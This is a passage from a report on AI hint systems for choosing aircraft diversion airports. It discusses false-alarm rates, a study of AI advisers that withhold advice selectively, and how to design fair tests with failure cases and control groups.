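The system would therefore reject about 11 of 20 good airports. Even if it wrongly failed only 1% of harmless values, it would reject about three. This kind of label would be safer if it covered only hard limits, such as a runway that is closed or much too short, and left the pilot to judge a slightly wet runway. The screen should also show which criterion an airport failed, so the pilot can overrule the rejection.

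#### Fewer hints for whom?

Users may react differently to a system that often stays silent, depending on how expert they consider themselves. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, randomly gave people making a series of personal finance decisions one of two AI advisers. One gave advice every time, while the other withheld it for some decisions and told users that it would advise selectively. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective adviser's advice, while those who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less of it.

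Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who constantly received advice accepted less and less of it over time, and that occasionally withholding it reduced this decline. The researchers withheld advice at random and kept its quality the same, so better advice cannot explain the result. They think constant advice wears experts out because experts have to keep comparing it with their own judgement.

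This is some reason to expect that pilots would pay more attention to a table with fewer marks and a clear explanation of when it marks something. But the experiment tested financial advice, and it counted people as experts if they rated their own knowledge highly. The advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it was good. If some of the remaining marks were wrong, pilots might trust those more too.

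### Testing a new hint system

The studies so far suggest that a fair test should include at least one group that works without hints, using the same table with the same plain data. Without this group, researchers may blame the AI for mistakes that people make anyway. In the meal experiment, 64% of people followed a wrong suggestion shown immediately, but 51% of those without AI got the same meals wrong too. A second comparison, with the tools people normally use, would show whether the whole system is worth adopting.

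The test also needs cases in which the hints fail. For a diversion system, these are four useful cases:

| Case | Example | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | A crosswind too strong for an aircraft with one engine | The pilot chooses the airport anyway |
| Needless mark | A slightly wet but safe runway | The pilot rejects a good airport |
| Missing mark | A closed runway that the database lists as open | The pilot chooses the airport |
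| Fact the system doesn't cover | Heavy traffic at the usual alternative | The pilot never considers it |

These failures should appear in separate cases, not together as on the Hamburg flight, so that researchers can tell how much each contributes.

Failures should also be rare, or participants will learn to distrust the system. If 100 pilots each made ten decisions and encountered one failure, researchers would have 100 failures to study, even though the hints worked 90% of the time. Participants should also know roughly how reliable the system is. Otherwise, it may be reasonable for them to follow bad hints, which was Collins's objection to earlier experiments.

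For each case, researchers should record whether the user was right, made the mistake the hint encouraged, or made some other mistake. They should report false alarms and missed problems separately, because a change in how much evidence users require before reporting a problem can cause almost no change in accuracy. In the veterinary study, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output at once wrongly reported 41% of absent findings, while those who decided first wrongly reported 36%. The two groups missed a similar share of the findings that were present, 27% and 25%.

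Researchers should test remedies by changing one feature at a time. To test grey marks that flag unchecked facts, they would give one group the usual table and another the same table with the marks added. They should count time spent studying the table before an emergency as a drawback. They should also report how many people gave up, and analyze the most skilled users separately, since hints may harm them while helping everyone else.

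Before the test starts, the team should decide how many good airports it would let pilots reject for each dangerous one they avoid. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever ratio the system achieved.
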